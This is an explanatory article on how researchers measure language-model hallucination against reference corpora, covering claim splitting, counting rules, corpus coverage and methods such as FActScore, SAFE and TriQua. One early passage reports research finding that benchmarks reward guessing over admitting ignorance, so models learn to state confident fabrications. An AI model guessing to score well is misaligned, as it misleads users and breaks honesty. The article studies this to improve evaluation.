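# Measuring hallucination in language models against a reference corpus, and how the check differs by field

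## What it means to check an answer against a corpus

A language model is a program that writes text word by word, following patterns in a large body of existing writing, its training data. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that a chosen reference contradicts or does not support. To measure hallucination, researchers commonly split an answer into single claims, compare each claim with a body of trusted text, called the reference corpus, and count the hallucinations. The corpus may be an encyclopedia, a database of court decisions, a set of clinical guidelines or a registry of software packages.

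In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular systems what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund traded in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know. The paper traces such answers to two causes. First, some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from the rest of its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, for example, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first round of training. Second, later in development, most of the tests used to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing.

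To identify "Perfect Guard Group Buy" as a hallucination, someone has to compare it with something else, because the wording alone doesn't show it. Researchers disagree about what to compare it with.

### Truth, groundedness and training data

A claim can be checked against the world to see whether it is true. It can also be checked against the text the model was given, such as an article to summarise, to see whether it is grounded, meaning backed by that text. A third option is to check whether the claim agrees with the model's training data.

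The word "hallucination" first referred to output that was not grounded in its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that it originally described machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence, and that research on automatic summaries then adopted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any part of a summary that the source document does not support as a hallucination. In one example, the source article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, and a model's summary places the election in 2016. The year is correct, but it is a hallucination under this definition because the article does not mention it.

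Their study also shows how far the two standards can differ. Annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by models and some by the articles' own journalists. All three annotators marked at least one word as hallucinated in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, against 73.1% for the best model. The journalists had written their summaries as introductions, which included facts that the rest of the article did not repeat, and Maynez and colleagues presumed these facts were accurate. But over 90% of the material that the models added from outside the article was wrong. An ungrounded statement was therefore much more likely to be false if a 2020 model had written it than if a journalist had.

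Some researchers deliberately measure whether a source supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test in which a statement passes if an ordinary listener would agree with it once "According to" and the name of the source are put in front. If the source gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and his first solo album as November 1968, then "according to the source, he was 25 when it came out" passes, although the number 25 is not in the text. Whether the source is trustworthy has to be measured separately. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) applies an equally strict standard to summaries of academic papers. If the papers describe how a city carried out a transport policy, and the summary adds that the policy was meant to address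 sustainability, the addition is a hallucination unless the papers give that aim, even if other sources would confirm it.

The training-data standard is less intuitive. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that it can be hard, even controversial, to say what is true, whereas the training data and the user's input are definite. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is now false, but they do not call it a hallucination because it matches the training data. Conversely, the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) classes a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it.

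Outsiders can seldom search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, so in practice the test becomes a check against an encyclopedia again. Where researchers can search large training corpora, the results support treating whether an answer matches the training data and whether it is true as separate questions. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, traced models' errors back to such corpora. The names of nonexistent software packages that models had recommended often appeared there verbatim. When models were wrong about where US senators had studied, the corpora often contained the correct information.

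The table sets out four cases. The last is the mirror image of the "2016" summary: a perfectly faithful answer to a false document.

| Case | True? | Backed by the text given? | In line with the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary adds "2016"; its article has no year | Yes | No | Very likely |
| A model with data up to September 2023 gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics in late 2024 | No | No text given | Yes |
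| A document puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars; asked where they were according to the document, a model answers "Paris" | Yes | No | Depends on where the data end |
| Same document and question; the model answers "Mars" | No | Yes | No |

Liu and colleagues try to cover these uses with one scheme, which requires anyone who reports a hallucination to first state what counts as the reference, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The model has hallucinated if the passage takes precedence over real-world fact, but not if the order is reversed. The scheme explains how two careful studies can label the same sentence differently. It does not settle which source should take precedence,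 and Liu and colleagues admit that this can be a matter of judgement.

### Supported, contradicted, not addressed

Once the reference is fixed, it can support a claim, contradict it, or not address it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used these three categories to label 185,445 short claims against Wikipedia.

A sentence in the corpus can appear to contradict a claim without ruling it out. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" when the evidence only describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. A contradiction would require something more explicit, such as a refused application for Canadian citizenship.

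In an invented example, someone asks a model about the Harrow Lane footbridge, and it replies: "The bridge opened in 1931. It is 210 metres long. Ana Ferreira designed it." The reference corpus is the town archive, and its only entry on the bridge gives an opening date of May 1931 and a length of 180 metres. The archive supports the first claim, contradicts the second and does not address the third.

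Now score the answer. A rule that counts only contradictions finds one hallucination in three claims, or 33%. A rule that counts everything unsupported finds two in three, or 67%. In general, if an answer has *n* claims, of which the corpus contradicts *c* and does not address *u*, the two rates are

*c / n* and *(c + u) / n*,

and they differ by exactly the share of claims on which the corpus is silent. That share can be large. Let the model add seven correct details about the bridge that the archive never recorded, and the first rate drops to 10% while the second climbs to 90%.

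Studies differ on whether an unsupported claim counts as a hallucination. Ravichander and colleagues count every claim that their reference does not support, including true claims when a model is summarising a given text. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic consistency checks, likewise puts refuted and neutral claims in a single class, "inconsistent". Liu and colleagues count only false claims and keep "unknown" as a separate verdict.

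The stricter rule is useful because a corpus rarely contradicts an invented claim. No reference work contains the sentence "PGGB does not stand for Perfect Guard Group Buy", so a rule that counts only contradicted claims will miss most fabrications. But the stricter rule can also penalize true claims. If Ferreira really did design the bridge, it counts that claim as an error only because the archive is incomplete. According to the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), true facts from outside the source could even improve a summary.

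When a reference is complete, the absence of an item from it contradicts any claim that the item exists. Liu and colleagues describe a payment page with two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and a model that tries to click "Submit". They stipulate that the page's code lists every button, so a button missing from the code does not exist. Unlike an encyclopedia, a full registry of software packages comes close to meeting this condition.

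### Retrieval, and the steps of the check

Many current systems draw on more than their training to answer questions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents from a database and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model, which is itself unchanged, then composes its answer from them. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, RAG is appealing for medicine because the sources can be limited to a pre-approved set, answers can cite their sources, and the system can more safely decline to answer when the documents contain no evidence.

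RAG reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, supposedly a place on the east coast above New York. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. The document contradicts the first two claims and doesn't mention the population. The same paper notes that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misread a document or fail to resolve a conflict between two of them, and some questions require an inference that no document contains. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in small artificial worlds where every fact is known, similarly found that frontier models made almost no errors about what they could directly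 observe, but still hallucinated when they had to rely on memory or work out what would happen next.

A checker can compare a RAG system's answer with the documents the system fetched, which tests groundedness, or with a wider corpus, which comes closer to testing truth. Under one definition for legal research tools, an answer must pass both tests.

Whatever the system, the check runs through the same steps:

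1. **Extract the claims.** Break the answer into the smallest statements that a person could check on their own. FActScore, a method for scoring model-written biographies, works this way.
2. **Choose the corpus.** Decide which text counts, and in which version. Thorne and colleagues used the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages as they stood in June 2017.
3. **Find the evidence.** Search the corpus for the passages that bear on each claim.
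4. **Judge.** A verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
5. **Count.** Turn the verdicts into a rate.

How much work each step takes depends on the material. To test for invented software packages, Ravichander and colleagues gave models 1,085 programming problems, used a program to extract the name of every package the resulting code imported, and looked up each name in the Python Package Index, the public registry of Python packages. A single lookup was enough to find the evidence and judge it. Summaries have no such registry, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-3.5, split each summary into facts and decide whether the article supported each one. They checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 91%.

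A checker can reach the right verdict without finding the right evidence. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built for their Wikipedia claims chose the correct label 50.91% of the time, but only 31.87% of the time if it also had to produce the correct evidence. More than a third of its correct labels came without the right passage. The system is old and was weak even then, but reporting only a checker's verdicts would hide the same fault today.

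### Checking without a reference

Some methods don't use a corpus. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) have the model answer the same prompt many times (20 extra samples in their experiments) and measure how well each sentence of the original answer agrees with the new answers. They assume that a model's answers will be consistent about facts it has learned but vary when it makes something up. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group the repeated answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and treat a wide spread of meanings as a sign that the model may be making up its answer. Their method catches a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. They note that it does not help when a model is wrong in the same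 way every time.

A model can repeat the same wrong answer each time it is asked. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama 3 model gave identical answers in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of one set of high-confidence errors persisted through ten repetitions. For two small models in that paper, agreement between answers separated right from wrong barely better than chance. Comparing answers can still weed out many errors. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when its two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the total, and correct ones from 49% to 42%. Both attempts agreed on the remaining 14%, so those errors could only have been caught by checking against something outside the model.

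## Splitting an answer into claims

Most current methods for splitting an answer into claims go back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which scores model-written biographies against Wikipedia. It splits each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too large a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A checker must either fail all of such a sentence or call it "partly supported", and people disagree about what counts as partly supported. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, gives the same reason for using smaller units.

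### The FActScore formula

The score of one answer is the share of its atomic facts that the knowledge source supports:

*f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ I[C supports a]*

Here *y* is the answer, *A* is the list of atomic facts extracted from it, |*A*| is the number of facts in the list, *a* is any one of them, and *C* is the reference corpus. The term I[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and Σ adds these values for every fact in *A*. A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts it answers, excluding those it declines.

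A fact fails if Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it, so 1 − *f(y)* is the claim-level hallucination rate under the stricter counting rule in the footbridge example.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether *C* supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the texts in *C* don't conflict. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they mostly consist of specific details that a person can look up. Even so, their annotators disagreed about claims such as "Chadwick Boseman was a producer". Boseman was an actor who had produced one music video.

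One sentence in their data credits Ylona Garcia with appearances in various TV shows, and names three of them. It splits into eight facts, paraphrased here:

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| Garcia was in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
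| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

Annotators labeled a fact "irrelevant" if it mattered only when an earlier, unsupported fact was true, or if it had nothing to do with the person. The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%, but would score 4/6, or 67%, without the two irrelevant facts.

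Whether irrelevant facts are counted also affects the main results. The annotation guidelines describe them as facts to remove from the biography, but the published averages can be reproduced only if they stay in the total. PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, scored 71.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. If irrelevant facts are left out, the scores rise to about 85% and 65%, and the gap widens from 13 points to 21.

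### How small a claim should be

The Garcia sentence can score anything from 0% to 67%, although neither the sentence nor Wikipedia changes:

| Way of splitting | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence, all or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| One claim per named show | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| The eight published facts | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| The same without the irrelevant facts | 6 | 4 | 67% |

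Experts sometimes divide an answer into larger or smaller claims than a model does. Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, propose the atomic facts. Human annotators then split 18% of the proposed facts further and merged 34%.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared six splitting methods on the same texts, biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models. The methods that prompt a language model to do the splitting divided a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into five, six or eight claims, while the researchers split it into 15 by hand. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the splitting method.

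Most of that range comes from one method, a program called PredPatt that extracts claims from a sentence's grammatical structure. A language model then rewrote its output as ordinary sentences, but the results included "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and a mention of civil rights produced "Rights are civil". Wikipedia is unlikely to support either. Without PredPatt, the range is 33.0% to 35.3%. The method that produced the fewest claims, about 20 per biography, and the one that produced the most, about 44, both averaged 33.0%. So in this experiment, the size of the claims mattered less than whether they were faithful to the original sentence.

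Bad splitting can also change which model looks best. GPT-4 ranked first under the other five methods but third under PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, a much weaker model.

Overlapping claims are harder to notice. One of the biographies reports that John Nash showed a natural aptitude for mathematics when he was young, and that he took bachelor's and master's degrees in mathematics in 1948 at Carnegie Mellon University, then called the Carnegie Institute of Technology. FActScore's prompt splits this into nine claims, several of which repeat an earlier claim and add a detail. Six of the nine mention the subject of the degrees, so if the biography had the subject wrong, that one mistake would count as six errors, while a wrong year would count as only one. In the researchers' own split, which has 12 claims and no such repetition, either mistake would affect two claims. Giving every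 claim equal weight does not prevent this problem, because details that appear in more claims still have more effect on the score.

Wanner and colleagues wrote new examples for the language model to imitate when splitting text into claims, based on Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives either a property of one thing or a relation between things. With these examples, the model produced 42.3 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, compared with 31.7 with FActScore's examples. This measure is designed to give finer splitting a higher score, so it can't show that finer claims are more useful to someone checking an answer.

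The other remedy is to discard any claim that the original sentence does not support, since the splitter must have introduced it. With FActScore's splitting method, this removed fewer than 2% of the claims from ChatGPT's biographies, yet ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% to 59.9%. This is probably because the data include refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", and a splitter can still produce claims from them. A refusal that yields only unsupported claims scores zero and lowers the average, even if it contributes few claims.

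### Restoring the missing context

A claim may no longer make sense when separated from the text around it. Nobody can look up "He moved there the following year" without knowing who moved, where and after which year. Many methods therefore rewrite each claim to stand alone. FActScore has no separate step for this, but SAFE, a later method that checks claims with web searches, has one.

In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well SAFE extracts facts. They ran it on two models' answers to 14 questions from real users and had four people review the 451 extracted facts. The reviewers judged 12.68% of the facts to be incomplete, meaning that they needed more context to preserve their original meaning. For example, one answer discussed how far the price of gold could fall if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE left out that condition and extracted the claim that the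 price could drop by 20–50% or more. Of the incomplete facts, 51% had lost a condition, and 6% made a comparison without naming what they compared. Another 38% contained something ambiguous, such as a pronoun, so restoring pronouns would fix well under half of the incomplete facts.

SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer, compared with 24.5 that it extracted. The missed facts were relations between events, which writers signal with words like "afterward" or "due to". If an answer correctly describes two events but wrongly states that one caused the other, a checker that doesn't extract the causal claim can't find the error.

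The sample was small, and the annotators used a broad rule, counting a fact as incomplete if one of them was confident that it was or if two of them thought so. In a second, larger set of answers, chosen because SAFE did badly on them, people completed the incomplete facts by hand, which changed the verdict on 24.9% of them. Far fewer were judged supported and many more contradicted, so incomplete claims had made the answers look more accurate than they were. If the same share applied to the first sample, about 3% of all verdicts would change.

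VeriFact, the paper's proposed method, uses three language models to find incomplete and missing facts, then has a model rewrite the incomplete ones and add the missing ones. On the difficult answers, 22.5% of facts were incomplete under VeriFact, compared with 56.7% under SAFE, and missing facts fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. GPT-4o was both one of the three models and the judge of these results, which could have favoured VeriFact. When GPT-4o was not one of the three, the share of incomplete facts was 26.3%, so most of that gain does not depend on the overlap.

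Adding context makes claims longer, which brings back the problem that atomic facts were meant to solve. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" makes sense alone, but if only the year is wrong, the whole claim counts as wrong. To keep the context without merging everything into one unit, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core statement as a subject, a relation and an object (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches details as separate qualifiers, here the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. The verifier checks the core and its qualifiers together but marks which parts are wrong. Each part counts as one unit in the score, and repeated units count once. If only the year is wrong, the French example scores 2/3 instead of 0.

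TriQua's measured gains are small. On 157 of the FActScore biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points with a large Qwen model. The difference was 9.0 points for VeriScore, which keeps such details inside one longer claim, and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses only three-part statements. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models tested. However, the human scores came from counting atomic facts, so they lose the context that TriQua was designed to keep. TriQua's closer agreement with them shows that it counts in a similar way to FActScore's annotators, but doesn't show that it catches errors they would have missed.

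It may be better not to split short claims. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also tested the methods on difficult short claims that came with the evidence needed to check them. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, a verifier that read each claim whole scored slightly higher than TriQua with the largest Qwen model, and about four points higher with a smaller one. TriQua was often too strict because it rejected a claim whenever it found fault with any part.

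### Leaving out opinions and advice

Some sentences in an answer are not claims of fact, and most corpora can't be used to check them. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had annotators sort the sentences in 500 Chinese answers before splitting them. Of 2,907 sentences, the annotators classed 2,484 as fact, 258 as opinion and 64 as instruction. The rest were mostly rhetorical questions and connecting remarks. "Stephen Hawking is the greatest scientist in history" is an opinion, and "Don't blindly follow the trend anymore" is an instruction. The annotators split only the factual sentences, producing 4,956 claims.

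If a checker instead kept each opinion and instruction as one claim and found no support for any of them, a set of answers with no factual errors would have a hallucination rate of about 6%. FActScore's results contain some of this noise. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that five were subjective. In one case, the system had copied a journalist's praise of Boseman from Wikipedia without marking it as a quotation.

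Leaving out every instruction also excludes some that can be checked. For example, a clinical guideline can confirm or contradict "Don't take this medicine with alcohol". A filter that works well for questions about famous scientists could therefore leave the most dangerous part of a medical answer unchecked. One way to avoid this is to rewrite the advice as a factual claim before checking it, such as "The guideline advises against taking this medicine with alcohol".

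### True claims in a false paragraph

A paragraph can be false even if every claim taken from it is complete and true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave a Llama model passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on a swimmer and an American football figure with that name. The model combined them into one man, a swimmer with the real swimmer's birth year (1936) and the football figure's year of death (1970). Each claim is supported by one of the two pages, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100%.

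Their fix, D-FActScore, adds two steps. The checker groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then matches each group to one Wikipedia page. That page has to support every claim in the group. For the Hanley paragraph, the checker has to choose one of the two men, so the other man's details count as unsupported.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share and had human annotators score 100 biographies by each of three models:

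| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the original metric but lower on the corrected one. According to the paper, Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart. The names were chosen to cause confusion, so ordinary questions should produce smaller drops. An automatic version of the correction caught less than the annotators did, giving Llama 86.4% compared with their 78.4%.

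D-FActScore deals only with mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee give another example that it would miss, a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and the only error is the causal link between them.

### Sentences with conditions

Biographies are easy to split because most of their sentences are lists of facts. "Hitchcock died in 1980 in Bel-Air" implies both that he died in 1980 and that he died in Bel-Air, so a splitter can separate the two claims without changing what the writer asserted.

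Legal rules and medical advice often have a different structure. Take an invented rule: "A tenant who gives 30 days' notice in writing gets the whole deposit back, unless the tenant owes rent." A splitter that treats it like a biography might produce these claims:

- The tenant gives 30 days' notice.
- The notice is in writing.
- The tenant gets the whole deposit back.
- The tenant owes rent.

The rule has the form "if N, and not R, then D", so it doesn't imply N, R or D. The same is true of advice to take a certain dose unless the patient has kidney disease.

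This kind of splitting can lead a verifier to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose a model states the rule correctly, but the splitter produces the claim "The tenant gets the whole deposit back". A strict verifier may reject it because the law doesn't give every tenant that right, so the correct answer loses points. Now suppose the model gets the exception backwards and writes "even if the tenant owes rent". If the splitter drops that phrase, the remaining claim is that a tenant who gives 30 days' written notice gets the whole deposit back. A lenient verifier will accept this claim because the law uses almost the same words.

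In VeriFact's audit of answers to general questions, about one extracted fact in 15 had lost a condition. A splitter has more chances to make this mistake in texts full of rules and exceptions. Subject matter affects other methods too. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger had a language model judge whether extracted claims kept the meaning of the original text. For RefChecker, the share of claims that passed fell from 99.5% on biographies to 92.9% on longer answers about subjects such as business, psychology and virology. For TriQua, which can attach conditions as qualifiers, it fell only from 99.6% to 98.5%.

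Qualifiers would help with the tenancy rule. The core statement would be that the tenant gets the whole deposit back, with the notice period, the written form and the exception for unpaid rent as qualifiers. But some exceptions have exceptions, for instance if disputed rent does not count as rent owed. TriQua cannot represent this directly because its qualifiers can modify only the core statement, not other qualifiers.

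Partial credit also suits this rule less well than it suits the population of France. If the model reverses the exception and gets everything else right, TriQua's scoring gives it three units out of four, but a tenant who owes rent would still be entirely misled. If the answer contains only this rule, the same mistake produces a hallucination rate of 0% when the splitter drops the exception, 25% when it makes the exception a separate unit, and 100% when it keeps the rule whole.

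## Choosing the corpus, and what it leaves out

After splitting an answer into claims, a checker needs something to compare them with. Ravichander and colleagues named one "source of truth" for each of their tasks, such as the Python Package Index for software and the academic search engine Semantic Scholar for references. They acknowledged that a different source could lead to different verdicts.

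### Kinds of corpus

Most studies use one of five kinds of reference corpus:

| Corpus | Who maintains it | What it leaves out | How it dates | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia, usually a saved copy of Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | Obscure subjects and fine detail | The copy stops on the day someone saves it | Anyone |
| Open web | Nobody as a whole | Pages behind paywalls, or that the search engine misses | It changes daily, so nobody can repeat a check exactly | Mostly anyone |
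| Professional database | A publisher or public body | Anything outside its remit; public case-law databases also have gaps | It depends on the editors; clinical guidelines also differ by country and date | Often subscribers only |
| Registry | The organisation that runs it; authors add entries | Deleted items, and other names for listed items | New items appear once someone registers them | Usually anyone |
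| Documents supplied with the question | Whoever wrote or chose them | Everything else | They are as old as their text | Whoever runs or uses the system |

Wikipedia is free and broad, but its language editions vary greatly in size. *FactNet* (2026), a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikidata, covers 316 languages. The 71 largest account for 84.3% of its fact records, and the 151 smallest for 2.9%. *Multi-FAct* (2024) ran FActScore against non-English Wikipedia articles and found that its estimates were less accurate when those articles were short. English Wikipedia can't always substitute for them, because many local subjects, such as regional politicians, have no English article.

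The best corpus also depends on the claim. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) searched PubMed, Wikipedia and Google for evidence while keeping the rest of the check the same. PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, worked better for specialised claims, and Wikipedia for everyday health concerns.

Checking against a larger corpus can catch fewer errors. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic checker on 86 sentences that clinicians had judged false in answers about mental health and pregnancy. The checker contradicted 22 of the sentences when it used a fixed collection of 30.3 million passages from medical papers and textbooks, 15 when it used Google, and 13 when it used Google Scholar. The researchers also found that even respected medical websites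 can contain false statements. The differences are only a few sentences, but they give no reason to assume that adding the web makes a check stricter.

Even a complete registry can fail to confirm a true claim if it lists the item under another name. For example, Ravichander and colleagues counted "rest_framework" as a hallucinated package name. Programmers do import a package under that name, but the Python Package Index lists it as "djangorestframework". Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of the rejected names appeared in its training data or in a similar collection of text. Some were packages no longer in use, some were parts of other packages, and some were files within a single project. A failed lookup therefore doesn't always mean that the model invented the name.

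### When silence counts as error

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 920 are true and 80 are false. The corpus confirms 85% of the true claims, or 782, and doesn't address the other 138. A checker that catches all the false claims, but also counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination, will report 80 + 138 = 218 hallucinations, a rate of 21.8%, when the true error rate is 8%.

In general, let *e* be the share of claims that are false and *c* the coverage, meaning the share of true claims that the corpus can confirm. The reported rate is

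*r = e + (1 − e)(1 − c)*

The first term is the share of claims that are false, and the second is the share that are true but that the corpus cannot confirm. If coverage rises to 95% and the model makes the same errors, the second term falls from 13.8% to 4.6%, and the reported rate falls from 21.8% to 12.6%. A model that is equally accurate in two fields can therefore have reported rates about nine percentage points apart because the corpus covers one field better than the other.

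Low coverage also makes improvement look smaller. At 85% coverage, halving the true error rate from 8% to 4% lowers the reported rate only from 21.8% to 18.4%, and a model that made no errors would still have a reported error rate of 15%.

A researcher who knew the coverage *c* could calculate the error rate *e* from the reported rate *r*, since *e* = 1 − (1 − *r*)/*c*. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in *c*. If the reported rate is 21.8% and the researcher puts coverage at 90% when it is really 85%, the estimated error rate is 13.1% instead of 8%.

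Coverage is hard to measure because it requires a list of true claims that does not come from the corpus. Huang and colleagues made a rough comparison by searching the medical collection for the titles of documents that four existing test sets used as evidence. The collection contained 90% of the titles for SciFact, a set of claims from research papers, but only 14% for CovidFact, whose evidence came from web pages. These figures show that one corpus can suit one set of claims far better than another, even within medicine. They are not values of *c*, because a different document may support the same claim.

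The formula also assumes that the checker catches every false claim, which is optimistic. When Huang and colleagues counted every verdict other than "supported" as an error, their checker caught only 48 of the 86 false sentences, or 56%. If a checker catches a share *d* of the false claims, the first term becomes *d* × *e*. With 8% errors, 85% coverage and *d* at 56%, the reported rate is 18.3%, and about three quarters of the reported hallucinations are true claims.

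Complete coverage does not guarantee a correct score either. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) ran FActScore with each generated text as its own reference. The corpus therefore contained every claim, but the score did not always reach 100%.

Some tests avoid gaps in coverage by controlling what is true. Liu and colleagues propose doing this with games and simulated databases. Bang and colleagues ask about things that don't exist, such as a bookshop in Hong Kong called Storyhouse, so they can count any details in the answer as invented. Both methods make it clear whether an answer is wrong, but neither measures how often a model is wrong about real law or medicine.

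### Reporting silence separately

Another solution is to report contradicted claims and unaddressed claims separately. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, without a search tool. The first subject was the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied subjects for further articles.

To check an article, another model extracted up to ten claims and compared them with the Wikipedia page on the same subject. It labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". It could choose "refuted" only if the page contradicted the claim. A program then corrected any "refuted" verdict if the only reason given was that the page did not mention the claim.

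For subjects without a Wikipedia page, the researchers used a list of 133 websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites, journals and news agencies. The results below are for articles by GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model:

| Articles | Corpus | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 567 with a Wikipedia page | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| 311 from the same sample without one | Listed websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |
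| 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects | Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| The same 1,000 | Listed websites | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

For the random sample, the hallucination rate is about 1% if only refuted claims count and about 32% if every unsupported claim counts.

Saeed and Razniewski attribute most of that difference to gaps in the evidence. Among sampled subjects two links from Bush, 92% had a Wikipedia page, and those pages supported an average of 84.6% of the claims. Six links away, only 51% had a page, and the average fell to 56.0%. The share of claims refuted stayed at about 1%, so they conclude that the model was not making more false claims about obscure subjects.

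The same figures would appear if the model invented more details as subjects became more obscure, because few pages would contradict the inventions. Kalai and colleagues give some reason to expect this, arguing that models often get facts wrong when those facts appear only once in their training data. Unless the insufficient claims are checked against other sources, we can conclude only that the true error rate is probably between 1% and 32%. The method also makes Wikipedia's coverage look worse than it is, because the checker reads only one page per subject and another page might confirm the claim.

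The last two rows of the table show the effect of the corpus most directly, since the model and articles are the same. Changing the reference from Wikipedia to the listed websites raises the unsupported share from 14% to 24%. On these subjects, it also narrows the lead of GPT-5-mini's articles over Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, from 6.9 points to 2.9.

Limited access may explain part of the websites' lower coverage. The list includes UpToDate, a clinical reference sold by subscription, and several journals that charge readers. When a paywall blocks a page, the checker has at most the short extract from the search results. The checker also reads no more than three pages per subject.

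### Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data

*HalluLens* (Bang et al.) uses Wikipedia as a substitute for a model's training data. How well this substitute works depends on the type of question.

Checking against a reference corpus works fairly well for short questions written from a Wikipedia page, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. If the model trained on that page, its training data includes the answer, and a different answer conflicts with at least part of that data. Bang and colleagues also count unverifiable answers as hallucinations, which is reasonable because each question has a known answer.

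To treat every unsupported claim in a long answer as a hallucination, the researchers have to assume not only that the model trained on Wikipedia but also that Wikipedia contains everything relevant that the model learned elsewhere. For example, one prompt asks for the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion, and the checker searches Wikipedia for evidence on each claim in the reply. Wikipedia supported 71% of the claims that GPT-4o made in this test, so the other 29% counted as hallucinations, even though the model could have learned some of them from news reports.

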